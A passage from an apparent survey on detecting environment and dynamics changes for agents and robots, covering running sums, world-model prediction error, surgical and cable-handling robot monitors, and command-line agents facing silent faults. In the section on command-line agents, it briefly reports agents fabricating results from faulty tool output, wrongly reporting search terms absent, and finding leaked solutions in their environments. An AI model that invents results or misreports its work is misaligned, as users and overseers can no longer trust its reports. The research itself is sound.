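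If X is the agent's history and action and Y is its next observation, then P(Y|X) describes the environment's dynamics, meaning what actions do. A change in the dynamics is therefore a concept shift, and a monitor can detect it by using Y as well as X.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and a wiring fault swaps its left and right controls. Every position in the corridor is familiar, so a detector that scores one camera image at a time finds nothing unusual. But the world model predicts a step to the left and the robot moves right, so the prediction is wrong at the first step. If the fault later takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, an input-novelty detector could react too, though perhaps too late to help.

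### Adding up small errors

Suppose a wheeled robot's world model predicts a speed of 1.0 metres per second, and its errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then a wheel starts to slip, and the robot moves at 0.8 metres per second at every step, so each error is −2 standard deviations. One such error is weak evidence of slipping, because about one in 44 normal errors is at least that low.

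Engineers often combine weak evidence of this kind with a running sum, or CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the shortfall at step t in standard deviations, and k is a slack the engineer subtracts at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5, the slipping wheel's shortfall of 2 standard deviations adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to S at each step. S goes 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0, and passes a threshold of 5 at the fourth step.

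While the wheel works, z averages zero, and the slack keeps pulling the sum back down. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 steps. Raising the threshold to 8 would extend this to about 19,000 steps but delay the alarm for the slipping wheel from the fourth step to the sixth. A monitor that reacts only to single errors larger than any in 1,000 normal steps would have a threshold of about 3.2 standard deviations, so it would never detect a steady error of 2.

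Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied running sums to the prediction errors of a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), a learned model that uses a memory of earlier observations to predict a range of possible values for each measurement. The monitor samples several predictions, averages their distance from the real value, and keeps a separate running sum for each measurement. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that someone has to choose the slack and the threshold for each environment, which requires some idea of how large the changes will be.

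### An alarm rule without a threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues propose a rule with no threshold to tune. They use DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and then learns to act inside it. At each step, the world model does the following:

1. It summarises the earlier images and actions in a vector h.
2. From h alone, it predicts a probability distribution for z, a compressed code for the current image.
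3. When the new image x arrives, it computes the distribution of z again, this time from both h and x.

If the environment behaves as it did in training, the image adds little to what h already predicted, so the two distributions are close. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how far apart they are. It is the average of log(p/q) under p, so it is zero when the distributions are identical and large when q gives a low probability to codes that are likely under p.

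The rule also needs two deliberately handicapped versions of the distribution, one computed from the image without any history and one computed from neither. There is no alarm as long as

D(both ‖ history only) ≤ D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image only)

The left side measures the error of the history-based prediction. The right side measures how much closer a prediction from the image alone comes to the final distribution than a prediction made with no information. The monitor raises an alarm when the left side is larger than the right.

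For example, suppose z has only two values, "door open" and "door shut", and the agent has just turned the right key. From the history alone, the model gives "open" a probability of 90%. It gives whichever value the image shows 95% when it has both the history and the image, and 90% when it has only the image. With neither, it gives each value 50%. If the door opens, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.48, so there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, the right side is still 0.48 but the left side is 1.99, so there is an alarm.

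The rule's derivation assumes a perfectly trained model, and Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that the inequality can fail even when the environment has not changed, because the divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance. The rule also has no threshold, so an operator cannot adjust it to get fewer false alarms or faster detection.

### Changed appearance and changed dynamics

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world, four Atari games and several simulated robots, then altered the environments and ran the agents without further training. The rule's false-alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every unaltered environment. RIQN's rate, with settings tuned for each environment, averaged 0.31 on the Atari games and 0.28 on the robots. If these are rates per step, even 0.01 could mean ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode, a lot for a robot that stops at each one.

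Some alterations changed only how things look, and others changed what happens next. The AUROCs below use the size of the prediction error (the left side of the inequality) as the score.

| Environment | Change | What changed | AUROC, world model | AUROC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari) | All cars turn black | Appearance | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Freeway (Atari) | Cars become invisible but keep moving | Appearance | at least 0.99 | 0.94 |
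| Grid world | Every movement action is reversed | Dynamics | 0.991 | 0.89 |
| Grid world | The key no longer opens the door | Dynamics | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | Gravity grows stronger | Dynamics | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Pole on a cart | Joints become more damped | Dynamics | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Four-legged robot | Joints become more damped | Dynamics | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Detecting the black cars is weak evidence for the value of prediction, because a detector that only compared new images with old ones could also find them. The reversed actions are a much better test because the grid looks the same and only the link between action and result changes. The world model's rule detected this change almost at once, while RIQN took 2.3 steps on average.

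The rule failed badly on the four-legged robot. Doubling the extra damping did not improve detection (0.507), and the rule took about 90 to 113 steps on average to raise an alarm. The world model's input was camera images rather than joint positions and speeds, so slightly stiffer motion may have been hard to see from one frame to the next. The published results also don't report how well the robot still ran, so it is unclear how much the damping mattered.

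On the pole, with the larger increase in damping, RIQN raised an alarm after 1.7 steps on average, while the world model's rule took 25. But RIQN's AUROC there was 0.52, and its false-alarm rate for that robot reached 68%. Its speed is weak evidence of better detection, because a monitor that raises alarms most of the time will also raise one soon after a change.

These figures don't measure whether a change is harmful. In one version of Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air, the player suddenly had unlimited oxygen. In another, all the enemies disappeared. The world model's score separated these changes from normal play with AUROCs of at least 0.99 and 0.96, respectively, even though both make the game easier.

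Zollicoffer and colleagues also found that the randomness of the agent's choice of action could not serve as a warning, because it was only weakly related to the world model's surprise. Detection also depended on the type of world model. On Freeway, AUROCs were only 0.68 to 0.88 with a transformer-based world model, compared with at least 0.98 with DreamerV2.

### Prediction error compared with input density

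Running prediction-error and input-novelty detectors on the same faults would give a fairer comparison. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) did this in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tested eight detectors in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each fault began at step 166 of 500. The prediction-error detector sampled predictions from several neural networks, each of which gave a range of possible next states, and measured the distance from the real next state to the nearest sample. The density detector scored how rare an observation was in normal flights.

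| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay of its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0 steps |
| Engine command gets stuck | Density | 0.92 | 45 steps |
| Every movement becomes larger | Prediction error | 0.93 | 297 steps |
| Movements gradually become larger | Prediction error | 0.87 | 326 steps |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.64 | 334 steps |

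A delay of 334 steps means that no alarm came before the end of the flight.

The stuck engine changes what actions do, yet the density detector detected it best, because a lander that keeps firing the wrong engine soon reaches positions it never reached in normal flights. So the advantage of prediction error depends on how quickly a fault drives the agent into unfamiliar states, and also on the size of the fault. The prediction-error detector's AUROC was 0.93 when each movement became 120% larger, but 0.61 when the increase was only 15%.

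The main engine's AUROC of 0.64 probably understates the detector's performance, because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, including steps when the engine is off and the fault has no effect. If the engine fired on a third of those steps, and the detector separated these perfectly from normal steps but could not distinguish the rest from normal, its AUROC would be ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.5, or 0.67.

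The long delays are a more practical problem. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold for prediction error at the largest error in a held-out sample of normal flights. As with the slipping wheel, many errors after a fault were higher than normal for that moment of the flight but still below that maximum. A running sum of the same errors might have reacted sooner. But the benchmark's own running-sum detector did no better than chance on average over nine faults, so the choice of what to add up matters.

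The time within an episode can also distort detection results. Even in flights without a fault, prediction errors and several other scores tended to be higher after step 166 than before it. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty flight with the same steps of a normal one. This reduced the average AUROC of prediction error from 0.94 to 0.87. For another detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories diverge, the average fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

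### What counts as a normal error

A monitor needs a baseline for normal prediction error, which depends on what the agent is doing. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept the world model of a trained DreamerV3 agent (the successor to DreamerV2) running during use. At each step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations and rewards. After those 16 steps, the monitor averaged the absolute differences between the predicted and actual values.

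In one simulation, a two-legged figure was walking normally when gravity rose by 50%. It dropped to its knees and kept falling over as it tried to get up, and the world model's prediction error rose with every fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball at a target position when the gear ratio of its elbow tripled, so the joint turned further for the same command. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

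The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was still fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would therefore have raised a false alarm during the fetch. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of error to decide when an agent should resume learning, and finds a simple threshold sufficient because the error of a fully trained model stays mostly flat. As the arm example shows, the error does not stay flat in every task.

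Domberg and Schildbach report that they detected most of their changes, but that some were indistinguishable from noise in the average error. Individual measurements often still showed the change. The faulty elbow, for instance, produced its clearest error in the elbow's own rotation speed and little in the joints around it. Suppose a robot has 25 independent measurements, and a fault raises the error of one by three standard deviations. The average of all 25 rises by only 0.6 of its own standard deviation. Monitoring each measurement separately would reveal the fault, but 25 monitors also produce more false alarms than one.

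They also caution against reading the error as a measure of danger. A car that ends up slightly further along its lane than predicted can easily correct this, while the same error sideways is a greater threat. The monitor needs some knowledge of the task to tell the two apart. The study presents individual runs without false-alarm rates, so it demonstrates that the signal exists and not how reliable an alarm based on it would be. (They also tried the method on a real quadcopter; physical robots bring further difficulties.)

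A moving baseline can solve part of the problem. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applied a running sum to an agent whose error kept drifting because it was still learning. The monitor records the world model's training loss every 100 frames and compares it with the mean and standard deviation of about the last 100 readings. The running sum then uses a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. When gravity doubled for a simulated walker, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, with no false alarm beforehand.

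This was a large change. The loss has to average more than 4.5 standard deviations above its baseline to reach the threshold from zero in two readings. A moving baseline also adjusts to slow wear as readily as to slow learning, and Yang leaves gradual change to future work. Yang also tried the divergence on fresh observations, which is close to the signal that Zollicoffer and colleagues use, but it was too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably. This finding fits Zollicoffer and colleagues' poor results for damped joints better than their excellent ones for games.

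After an alarm, the agent still needs to choose how much of its old experience to keep. When gravity doubled, Yang found that an agent that discarded most of its old experience recovered much better than one that kept everything. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its old experience recovered to a score of about 900, compared with about 716 for the one that discarded it, because much of that experience was still valid.

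### Unfamiliar or changed

A prediction can fail because the world has changed or because the model never learned that part of the world. Zollicoffer and colleagues show this in a grid world where an agent learned to go from the left side of a map, through a door, to a goal on the right. They then disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task. An ideal monitor would raise an alarm only when the agent touched the disabled goal.

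Because nothing stopped the agent at the goal, it wandered back and saw the door from the right. That view had not changed, but the world model predicted it badly because the agent had had no reason to look back during training. The monitor flagged the view as new, and its accuracy was 0.49. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, the monitor's accuracy rose to 0.91.

So a good part of what prediction error detects is unfamiliarity, as with an input-novelty detector. As an agent improves, it visits fewer kinds of situation, so its world model has more gaps. Wider training fills them, but the researchers knew which gap to fill, and they point out that this is hard to reconcile with their premise that nobody can anticipate the changes.

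The same confusion appears when an agent changes its own behaviour. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, fitted simple linear models to the transitions an agent experienced and tracked the prediction errors with a running sum. They chose a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in 100 million steps, a rate that holds only if the model of normal errors is exact. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the detector found both changes of environment promptly, raised no false alarms and correctly told the three environments apart in 26 of 30 test runs.

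On a simulated two-legged runner, the detector reported an average of 26 changes per run, although there were only two. The test switched the runner between standing nearly still, moving at random and swinging its legs rhythmically, and false alarms were more common than with one fixed gait. Vicco Zarate and Vicco did not isolate the cause, but they suspect that a linear model fits a running body poorly and that each way of moving covers different states.

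To avoid depending on the agent's own actions, they reset the simulation at the end of each episode, played the same fixed sequence of 64 actions, and compared the body's response with earlier responses. This succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The starting position and actions (X, in the notation of concept shift) are always nearly the same, so a different response (Y) has to come from different dynamics.

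The probe must be chosen carefully, because single impulses, sine waves and steady frequency sweeps failed in every run. Probing also takes up 6.4% of each episode and requires a machine that can be returned to its starting position. Resetting is easy in a simulation but often impossible for a vehicle in traffic.

### Broken rules and untested actions

Some world models consist of explicit rules instead of a neural network. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes one called WorldCloner. Each rule lists conditions, an action and the expected effect. For example, if the agent has the yellow key, stands in front of a locked door and chooses "unlock", the door should unlock. WorldCloner learns these rules by observing what changes after each action, and widens or splits them when new observations require it.

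Suppose someone changes the lock so that only a blue key fits. When the agent tries the yellow key, the door stays locked, which breaks the rule that the yellow key opens it. WorldCloner raises an alarm when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. If a rule that still holds fails by accident 5% of the time, and independently each time, the chance of two failures in a row is only 0.25%. Unlike a rise in a neural network's average error, a broken rule also indicates what has changed.

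WorldCloner can do this because the grid world supplies the right symbols, such as the colour of each object and whether a door is locked. Its rules can only use these symbols. If the lock depended on something the symbols leave out, the rule would seem to hold sometimes and fail at other times. Balloch's experiments also measured how quickly agents relearned their tasks, but not how often the rule count raised false alarms. After the lock changed, WorldCloner needed about 980,000 steps to recover fully, compared with 530,000 for DreamerV2.

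Prediction error cannot reveal a change that an agent never encounters, however good its world model is. In another of Balloch's experiments, agents learned to take a long path around deadly lava, and then the lava became harmless, which opened a shortcut. DreamerV2 did not discover this in 2.5 million further steps. It stayed on the long path, where its predictions were still correct, and its world model still predicted that lava was deadly. WorldCloner and a standard agent without a world model found the shortcut because their behaviour varied a little at random, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react.

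Like the lender that refuses all type B applicants, the agent sees outcomes only for the actions it takes. Missing a shortcut is harmless, but a robot whose emergency brake has failed would also get no prediction error until it next tried to brake. An agent could occasionally test actions it has stopped using, just as the lender could approve a few applicants at random. Testing a brake on an empty road carries little risk, but an agent that steps into lava to check whether it is still deadly may not survive.

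## World-model prediction error in robots and software agents

Physical robots have noisier sensors than simulated ones, so prediction error might be less useful on them. Many robot monitors also use the world model's uncertainty, which sounds similar to prediction error but provides different information.

Suppose the world model of the robot with the slipping wheel predicts a speed of 1.0 metres per second, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.1. The model computes this uncertainty from the history and the chosen action, before the wheel turns, so it is a score on inputs and the equal-marginals proof applies to it. The robot then moves at 0.8 metres per second, so the prediction error, which depends on this outcome, is 0.2.

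At the first slip, the uncertainty is still 0.1. It may rise at the next step, because the history now contains a speed of 0.8 after a command for 1.0, which was rare in training. So uncertainty can reveal a change in the dynamics, but only after an outcome has entered the history. It may not rise even then, because a model can make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty when the history is unfamiliar.

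### Physical robots

Domberg and Schildbach flew a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a small square and hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked at the blow and fell once the drone regained its balance, as it did in a simulated version of the test. But the error fluctuated more in the real flight, and the predicted vertical speed was wrong throughout, probably because the real drone climbs more slowly than the simulated one. A lasting mismatch like this raises the normal level of error, so a fault has to be larger to stand out.

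Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared uncertainty with prediction error on a remotely operated two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The most common failure was a dropped cable. The world model learned only from successful runs. For each number in a compressed version of the next camera images, it predicted an average and a standard deviation. The uncertainty score was the average of these standard deviations, and the prediction error was the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers.

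Uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly and prediction error 87.9%. Ward and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the better signal, because a prediction can match the outcome by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. The evidence for this is thin, because the test had only seven successful and nine failed runs, and the gap of about 4 points is less than one run. In the failure they describe in detail, uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable, but it also rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in training but were not failures.

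They also tested the uncertainty scores in a simulation where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The scores were generally higher when they reduced the friction, which is consistent with the history effect above. The scores were also higher when they recoloured the block, and they warn that the monitor may raise alarms for harmless changes in appearance.

### Three scores from one world model

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They recorded 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four surgical-robot tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back synthetic tissue. Two tasks were simulated and two used a real robot. The researchers caused 230 of the failures, and in the other 90 the robot failed by itself.

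Their world model takes four compressed camera images and the next four commanded actions, and predicts the image at the end of those actions. It makes a prediction by gradually turning random noise into a possible image. The researchers calculated three scores from it:

- Prediction error is the distance between the actual compressed image and a single predicted one.
- Uncertainty is the spread of 16 predictions.
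- The inverse-transport score runs the model backwards from the actual image, to recover the noise that would have produced it. The score is ‖ε/σ‖², where ε is the recovered noise and σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. A high score means that the model could have produced this image only from very unlikely noise.

A one-dimensional example shows how prediction error, uncertainty and the inverse-transport score differ. Suppose the model predicts a tool's position with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres while the tool moves freely, and 0.1 millimetres while it holds a needle. In both cases, the prediction error is 1 millimetre. The uncertainty is the standard deviation, so it is the same wherever the tool ends up. The inverse-transport score is (1/2)² = 0.25 in the first case and (1/0.1)² = 100 in the second. It is in effect a prediction error measured against the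 normal spread of outcomes, so unlike the uncertainty, it depends on where the tool ends up.

For each score, the researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest value in 19 other successful runs of the same task. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the three scores detected these shares of the failures:

| Type of failure | Failed runs | Inverse transport | Prediction error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
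| Grasp, such as a dropped needle | 90 | 97% | 23% | 3% |
| Position, such as a misaligned ring | 50 | 82% | 14% | 12% |
| Scene, such as tissue that moves unexpectedly | 80 | 99% | 29% | 3% |
| Sensing and movement, such as blood on the camera | 100 | 99% | 12% | 2% |
| All | 320 | 96% | 20% | 4% |

The scores raised false alarms in 2, 6 and 0 of the 80 successful runs, respectively. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms, the detection rates were 97%, 29% and 7%, so the choice of threshold does not explain the differences.

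In one failure, similar to the swapped controls in the corridor example, the researchers changed how far and in which direction the simulated tool moved for a given command. The inverse-transport score detected all 20 of these runs, while prediction error detected 6 and uncertainty detected 1. A version of this score without information about the robot's actions detected 11, so the link between command and movement provided much of the evidence.

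In this study, uncertainty performed worse than prediction error, the reverse of Ward and colleagues' result. The study has 25 times as many test runs, but its uncertainty score is only an adaptation of theirs, since their model outputs its standard deviations directly. The failures also differ, because a robot that fumbles with a cable may already be in an unusual position, while a needle can slip out of a normal grip. Neither uncertainty nor raw prediction error detected any of the 20 runs in which the needle slipped, but the inverse-transport score detected all of them. A monitor therefore needs to observe the outcome and measure the error on a suitable scale.

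The result depends heavily on the camera. With a fixed camera showing the whole workspace, the inverse-transport score detected only 46% of failures. All the demonstrations came from one operator, so more varied surgery could be harder to monitor.

### Unusual observations and uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, an alternative that doesn't use a world model. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its choice of action is uncertain.

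FIPER measures novelty by training one neural network to imitate another, randomly initialised network on observations from successful runs. The two networks tend to disagree on new kinds of observation. It measures uncertainty by sampling many action sequences from the robot's control program and calculating how evenly they are spread over the available options. It uses entropy rather than variance because variance can be high even when the robot is choosing between plans that may both be good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and compares the sums with thresholds from successful runs.

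Across five tasks, FIPER, which requires both conditions for an alarm, detected 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs. When either condition was enough, it detected every failure but raised no alarm on only 5% of successful runs. Requiring both removes many alarms for unusual situations that the robot can handle.

FIPER uses only observations and the actions the control program would choose in response, so it is still an input-novelty detector. If a motor fault changes what an action does, FIPER cannot detect the fault until it leads to unusual observations. Huang and colleagues tested adapted versions of FIPER's two parts separately on the surgical tasks. The novelty score detected 42% of failures with the wrist camera, and the action score detected 29%. An alarm that required both could have detected at most 29% at the same thresholds.

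### Early warning or elapsed time

An alarm is most useful before the failure, but the usual tests can give a good score to a monitor that only tracks elapsed time. Successful runs typically stop when the robot finishes the task, while failed runs continue to a time limit. If every success ends by step 30 and every failure lasts until step 50, a clock that raises an alarm at step 31 classifies every run correctly without any sensor data.

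Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, calibrated such a clock the same way as FIPER and scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On one of them, another version of the T-shaped block task, the clock detected every failure and avoided false alarms on 94% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.97. FIPER detected 98% of failures but avoided false alarms on only 44% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71.

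The best balanced accuracy that any clock can achieve is

½ · (1 + D)

where D is the largest amount by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended, at any step. Anyone can calculate this from the lengths of the runs, before testing a monitor. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of runs. Li, Fan and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 816 new runs. When all runs had the same length, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.50. When they changed only the rule for ending a run, so that successes stopped early, it rose to 0.97.

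A fairer comparison includes only the runs still going at a given step. At a quarter of the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs left (chance is 0.5). But the clock did not significantly beat FIPER on any task when scored on a measure that gives earlier alarms more credit. Römer and colleagues proposed this measure because a monitor can have high accuracy even if it raises alarms only at the end of a run. So FIPER seems to provide some early information, though much less than its overall accuracy suggests.

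The audit also tested directly whether prediction error helps predict if a run will eventually fail. Five small networks predicted how a simulated robot arm would move after each action, and the researchers scaled the squared error by the predicted variance. Adding this error to a model that already used the task, the elapsed time and the arm's movements raised the AUROC by 0.0099. The increase was statistically distinguishable from zero, but only about half of the 0.02 that the researchers had set in advance as a useful improvement.

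The surgical result does not contradict this. Huang and colleagues counted a detection only if the score was above the threshold at or after the start of the failure, and the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the start on average. Delays ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the camera to 3.4 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. They did not compare the monitor with a detector that uses only elapsed time, but the short delays suggest that it reacted to the failures rather than to the length of the run. An alarm one second after a failure starts does not predict the failure, though it could still prevent further damage.

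### Command-line agents

AI agents that use a computer through typed commands also act on expectations about what will happen, although most of them do not calculate a numerical prediction error. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested whether such agents notice when those expectations fail. They created the test tasks in four steps:

1. Have a language model, GPT-5.5, solve an existing task, and list what its solution assumes about the computer.
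2. Change the computer so that one assumption is false, without telling the agent or changing the task's instructions or the criteria for success.
3. Check that the original solution now fails and that an adapted one works.
4. Keep the task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight new attempts, in a way that deals with the change.

In one task, the agent has to put two log files in an archive. The researchers changed a setting so that the usual command adds "raw/" to the start of each file's name. The command runs without an error, but the archive is wrong.

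In another task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The researchers stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds no matches. In one attempt, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, identified the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw files and found the encoding. In one of its attempts, GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

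The seven models' average success rate on the largest set of tasks fell from 84% to 53% after the changes. The next table shows how far two of the models got on the changed tasks.

| Share of attempts in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 81% | 80% |
| Identified what had changed | 79% | 55% |
| Found a way around it | 78% | 47% |
| Completed the task | 75% | 36% |

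The two models detected the changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 identified the cause much less often. It also repeated a failed approach in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only tasks that it could solve, and a judge based on the same model labelled the stages. The models date from 2026 but are no longer the strongest available.

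Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on changed tasks. Its success rate on new changed tasks rose from 11% to 28%, and its performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

Many of the changes in this study cause a visible error message, which makes them easier to notice. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Their false-alarm rate, the share of fault-free trials in which they reported a problem, was 27%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents invent results when they accept faulty data at first contact, before any retry.

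Noticing more faults does not necessarily lead to better results. In online shopping tasks, *RITE* (2026) found that silent errors cut success to roughly half. Adding a checker made agents notice problems and request the data again more often, but they completed few additional tasks. Preventing a wrong answer may be easier than recovering the right one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that agents warned about a suspect value still gave wrong answers 70% of the time. The rate was 18% when a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", and 1.7% when the software withheld the suspect value.

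Agents also sometimes fail to use helpful information that they come across unexpectedly. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. On one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of attempts but used it in only 37% to 50%. Some agents may have had a good reason to ignore it, since using a leaked solution can look like cheating.

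### Failed frames with correct predictions

A world model can predict everything correctly while the agent pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot takes the shortest route through a ward, and the hospital then decides that patients there need quiet at night. The doors and wheels behave as before, so the prediction error stays low even though the shortest route is no longer the best one. Singh and colleagues did not test this kind of change, because they kept every task's goal the same.

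An agent that also predicts its reward (a score for how well it is doing) can track the error in that prediction. In Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, the reward error rose clearly when gravity increased and when the robot arm's elbow became faulty. It could also reveal a new goal, but only if the reward changes with the goal. If the hospital subtracts points for noise at night, the robot's reward will be lower than predicted on its first noisy trip. If nobody updates the reward, there will be no error, so someone has to measure what the operator now wants, as with an outdated label. Reward error can also miss physical disturbances. It fell slightly when the broomstick hit the real quadcopter.

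Like a feature-based detector, prediction error misses anything that the model's encoder discards. Adding a detector that uses other information can partly remedy this, but it can't help with features that neither detector receives. Huang and colleagues combined the inverse-transport score with a novelty score that also used measurements of the robot's own position and movement. With the fixed camera, this raised the detection rate from 46% to 64% without any false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

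### Prediction errors that are hard to use

Some outcomes are unpredictable even for a perfect model. A robot that watches people roll dice will keep making large prediction errors even though nothing has changed. Scaling each error by its normal spread, as the inverse-transport score does, prevents these errors from causing constant alarms. But real changes in noisy quantities are still hard to detect. In the earlier example, a lasting shift of 1 millimetre is obvious in one step when the standard deviation is 0.1 millimetres, but when the standard deviation is 2 millimetres, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 34 independent steps to detect the shift with 90% power.

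Prediction error can also be measured only after the action, which may be too late if the action is irreversible. *ReAP* (2026) instead trains a monitor to predict the risk of failure given the robot's action. This forecast can allow a robot to be stopped in time, but it is still a score computed from inputs. It would miss an emergency brake that had failed but had not been used since, so an operator would still need safe tests like the one on an empty road.

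The size of the error also does not measure danger, as the car example showed. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, therefore treats surprise only as a reason to investigate, and uses separate estimates of several kinds of risk to decide how to respond.

Finally, the error does not identify which assumption failed. If a robot moves more slowly than predicted, the cause could be a worn motor, a slippery floor or a heavier load. Errors for individual measurements can narrow the search, as they did for the faulty elbow, but several causes can produce the same pattern. When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the agents recovered 72% of their lost performance on average. A monitor that could identify the failed assumption might give similar help, but it would need a model of what causes what.

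## Causal models of which relationship has changed

A causal model consists of a graph, whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, call each of these distributions a mechanism. Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the joint distribution:

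P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

For a variable with no causes in the graph, the mechanism is the variable's own distribution. The model assumes that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. A new thermostat, for example, changes how a heater responds to cold weather but not the weather itself. An operator can therefore test the mechanisms one at a time to find where a change began.

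### One changed mechanism

Suppose the lender's form also asks whether the applicant has a job. The graph now has three variables, with type affecting employment and both affecting repayment. When the large employer closes, many type A applicants lose their jobs, but people of the same type and employment status repay as often as before.

| Mechanism | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(type) | 50% are type A | 50% are type A |
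| P(job given type) | A: 90%, B: 50% | A: 40%, B: 50% |
| P(repays given type and job) | A with a job: 98%, A without: 18%, B: 10% | Same |

With these figures, type A's repayment rates are the same as in the original example. The rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90% before the closure and 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 18% = 50% afterwards.

If the lender compared each variable separately, it would find that the share of applicants with a job had fallen from 70% to 45% and the overall repayment rate from 50% to 30%. A test of mechanisms instead compares employment within each type, and repayment within each combination of type and employment. Only employment among type A applicants has changed. Budhathoki and colleagues' general version tests whether a variable is independent of the time period given its direct causes. If the variable is independent, its mechanism has not changed.

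### Concept shift and the choice of variables

If the form does not ask about jobs, the lender can estimate only the repayment rate for each type, which is an average over people with and without jobs:

P(repays | type) = P(repays | type, job) · P(job | type) + P(repays | type, no job) · P(no job | type)

The closure changes the weights in this average, so it is a pure concept shift for this lender. It is a covariate shift for a lender that records employment, because the probability of repayment given the recorded inputs is unchanged.

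The second lender could detect the closure without any outcomes. If it checks ten type A applications and raises an alarm when six or fewer applicants have jobs, the false-alarm rate is 1.3% and the power is 95%. Using job status in its model could also reduce the loss of accuracy. The accuracy of a model that approved only type A applicants with jobs would fall from 93% before the closure to 89% after it, while the accuracy of the model that uses only type falls from 90% to 70%.

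But recording employment helps only with events that act through employment. If a new law made default less costly, people of every type and employment status might repay less often, and the lender would face a pure concept shift again. The lender could record more variables, but it cannot foresee every cause. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a scale of causal models that runs from the microscopic laws of physics, where no mechanism ever changes, to models with a few variables and many unmeasured causes, where every mechanism changes. So whether an event counts as a concept shift depends partly on which variables the operator includes in the model.

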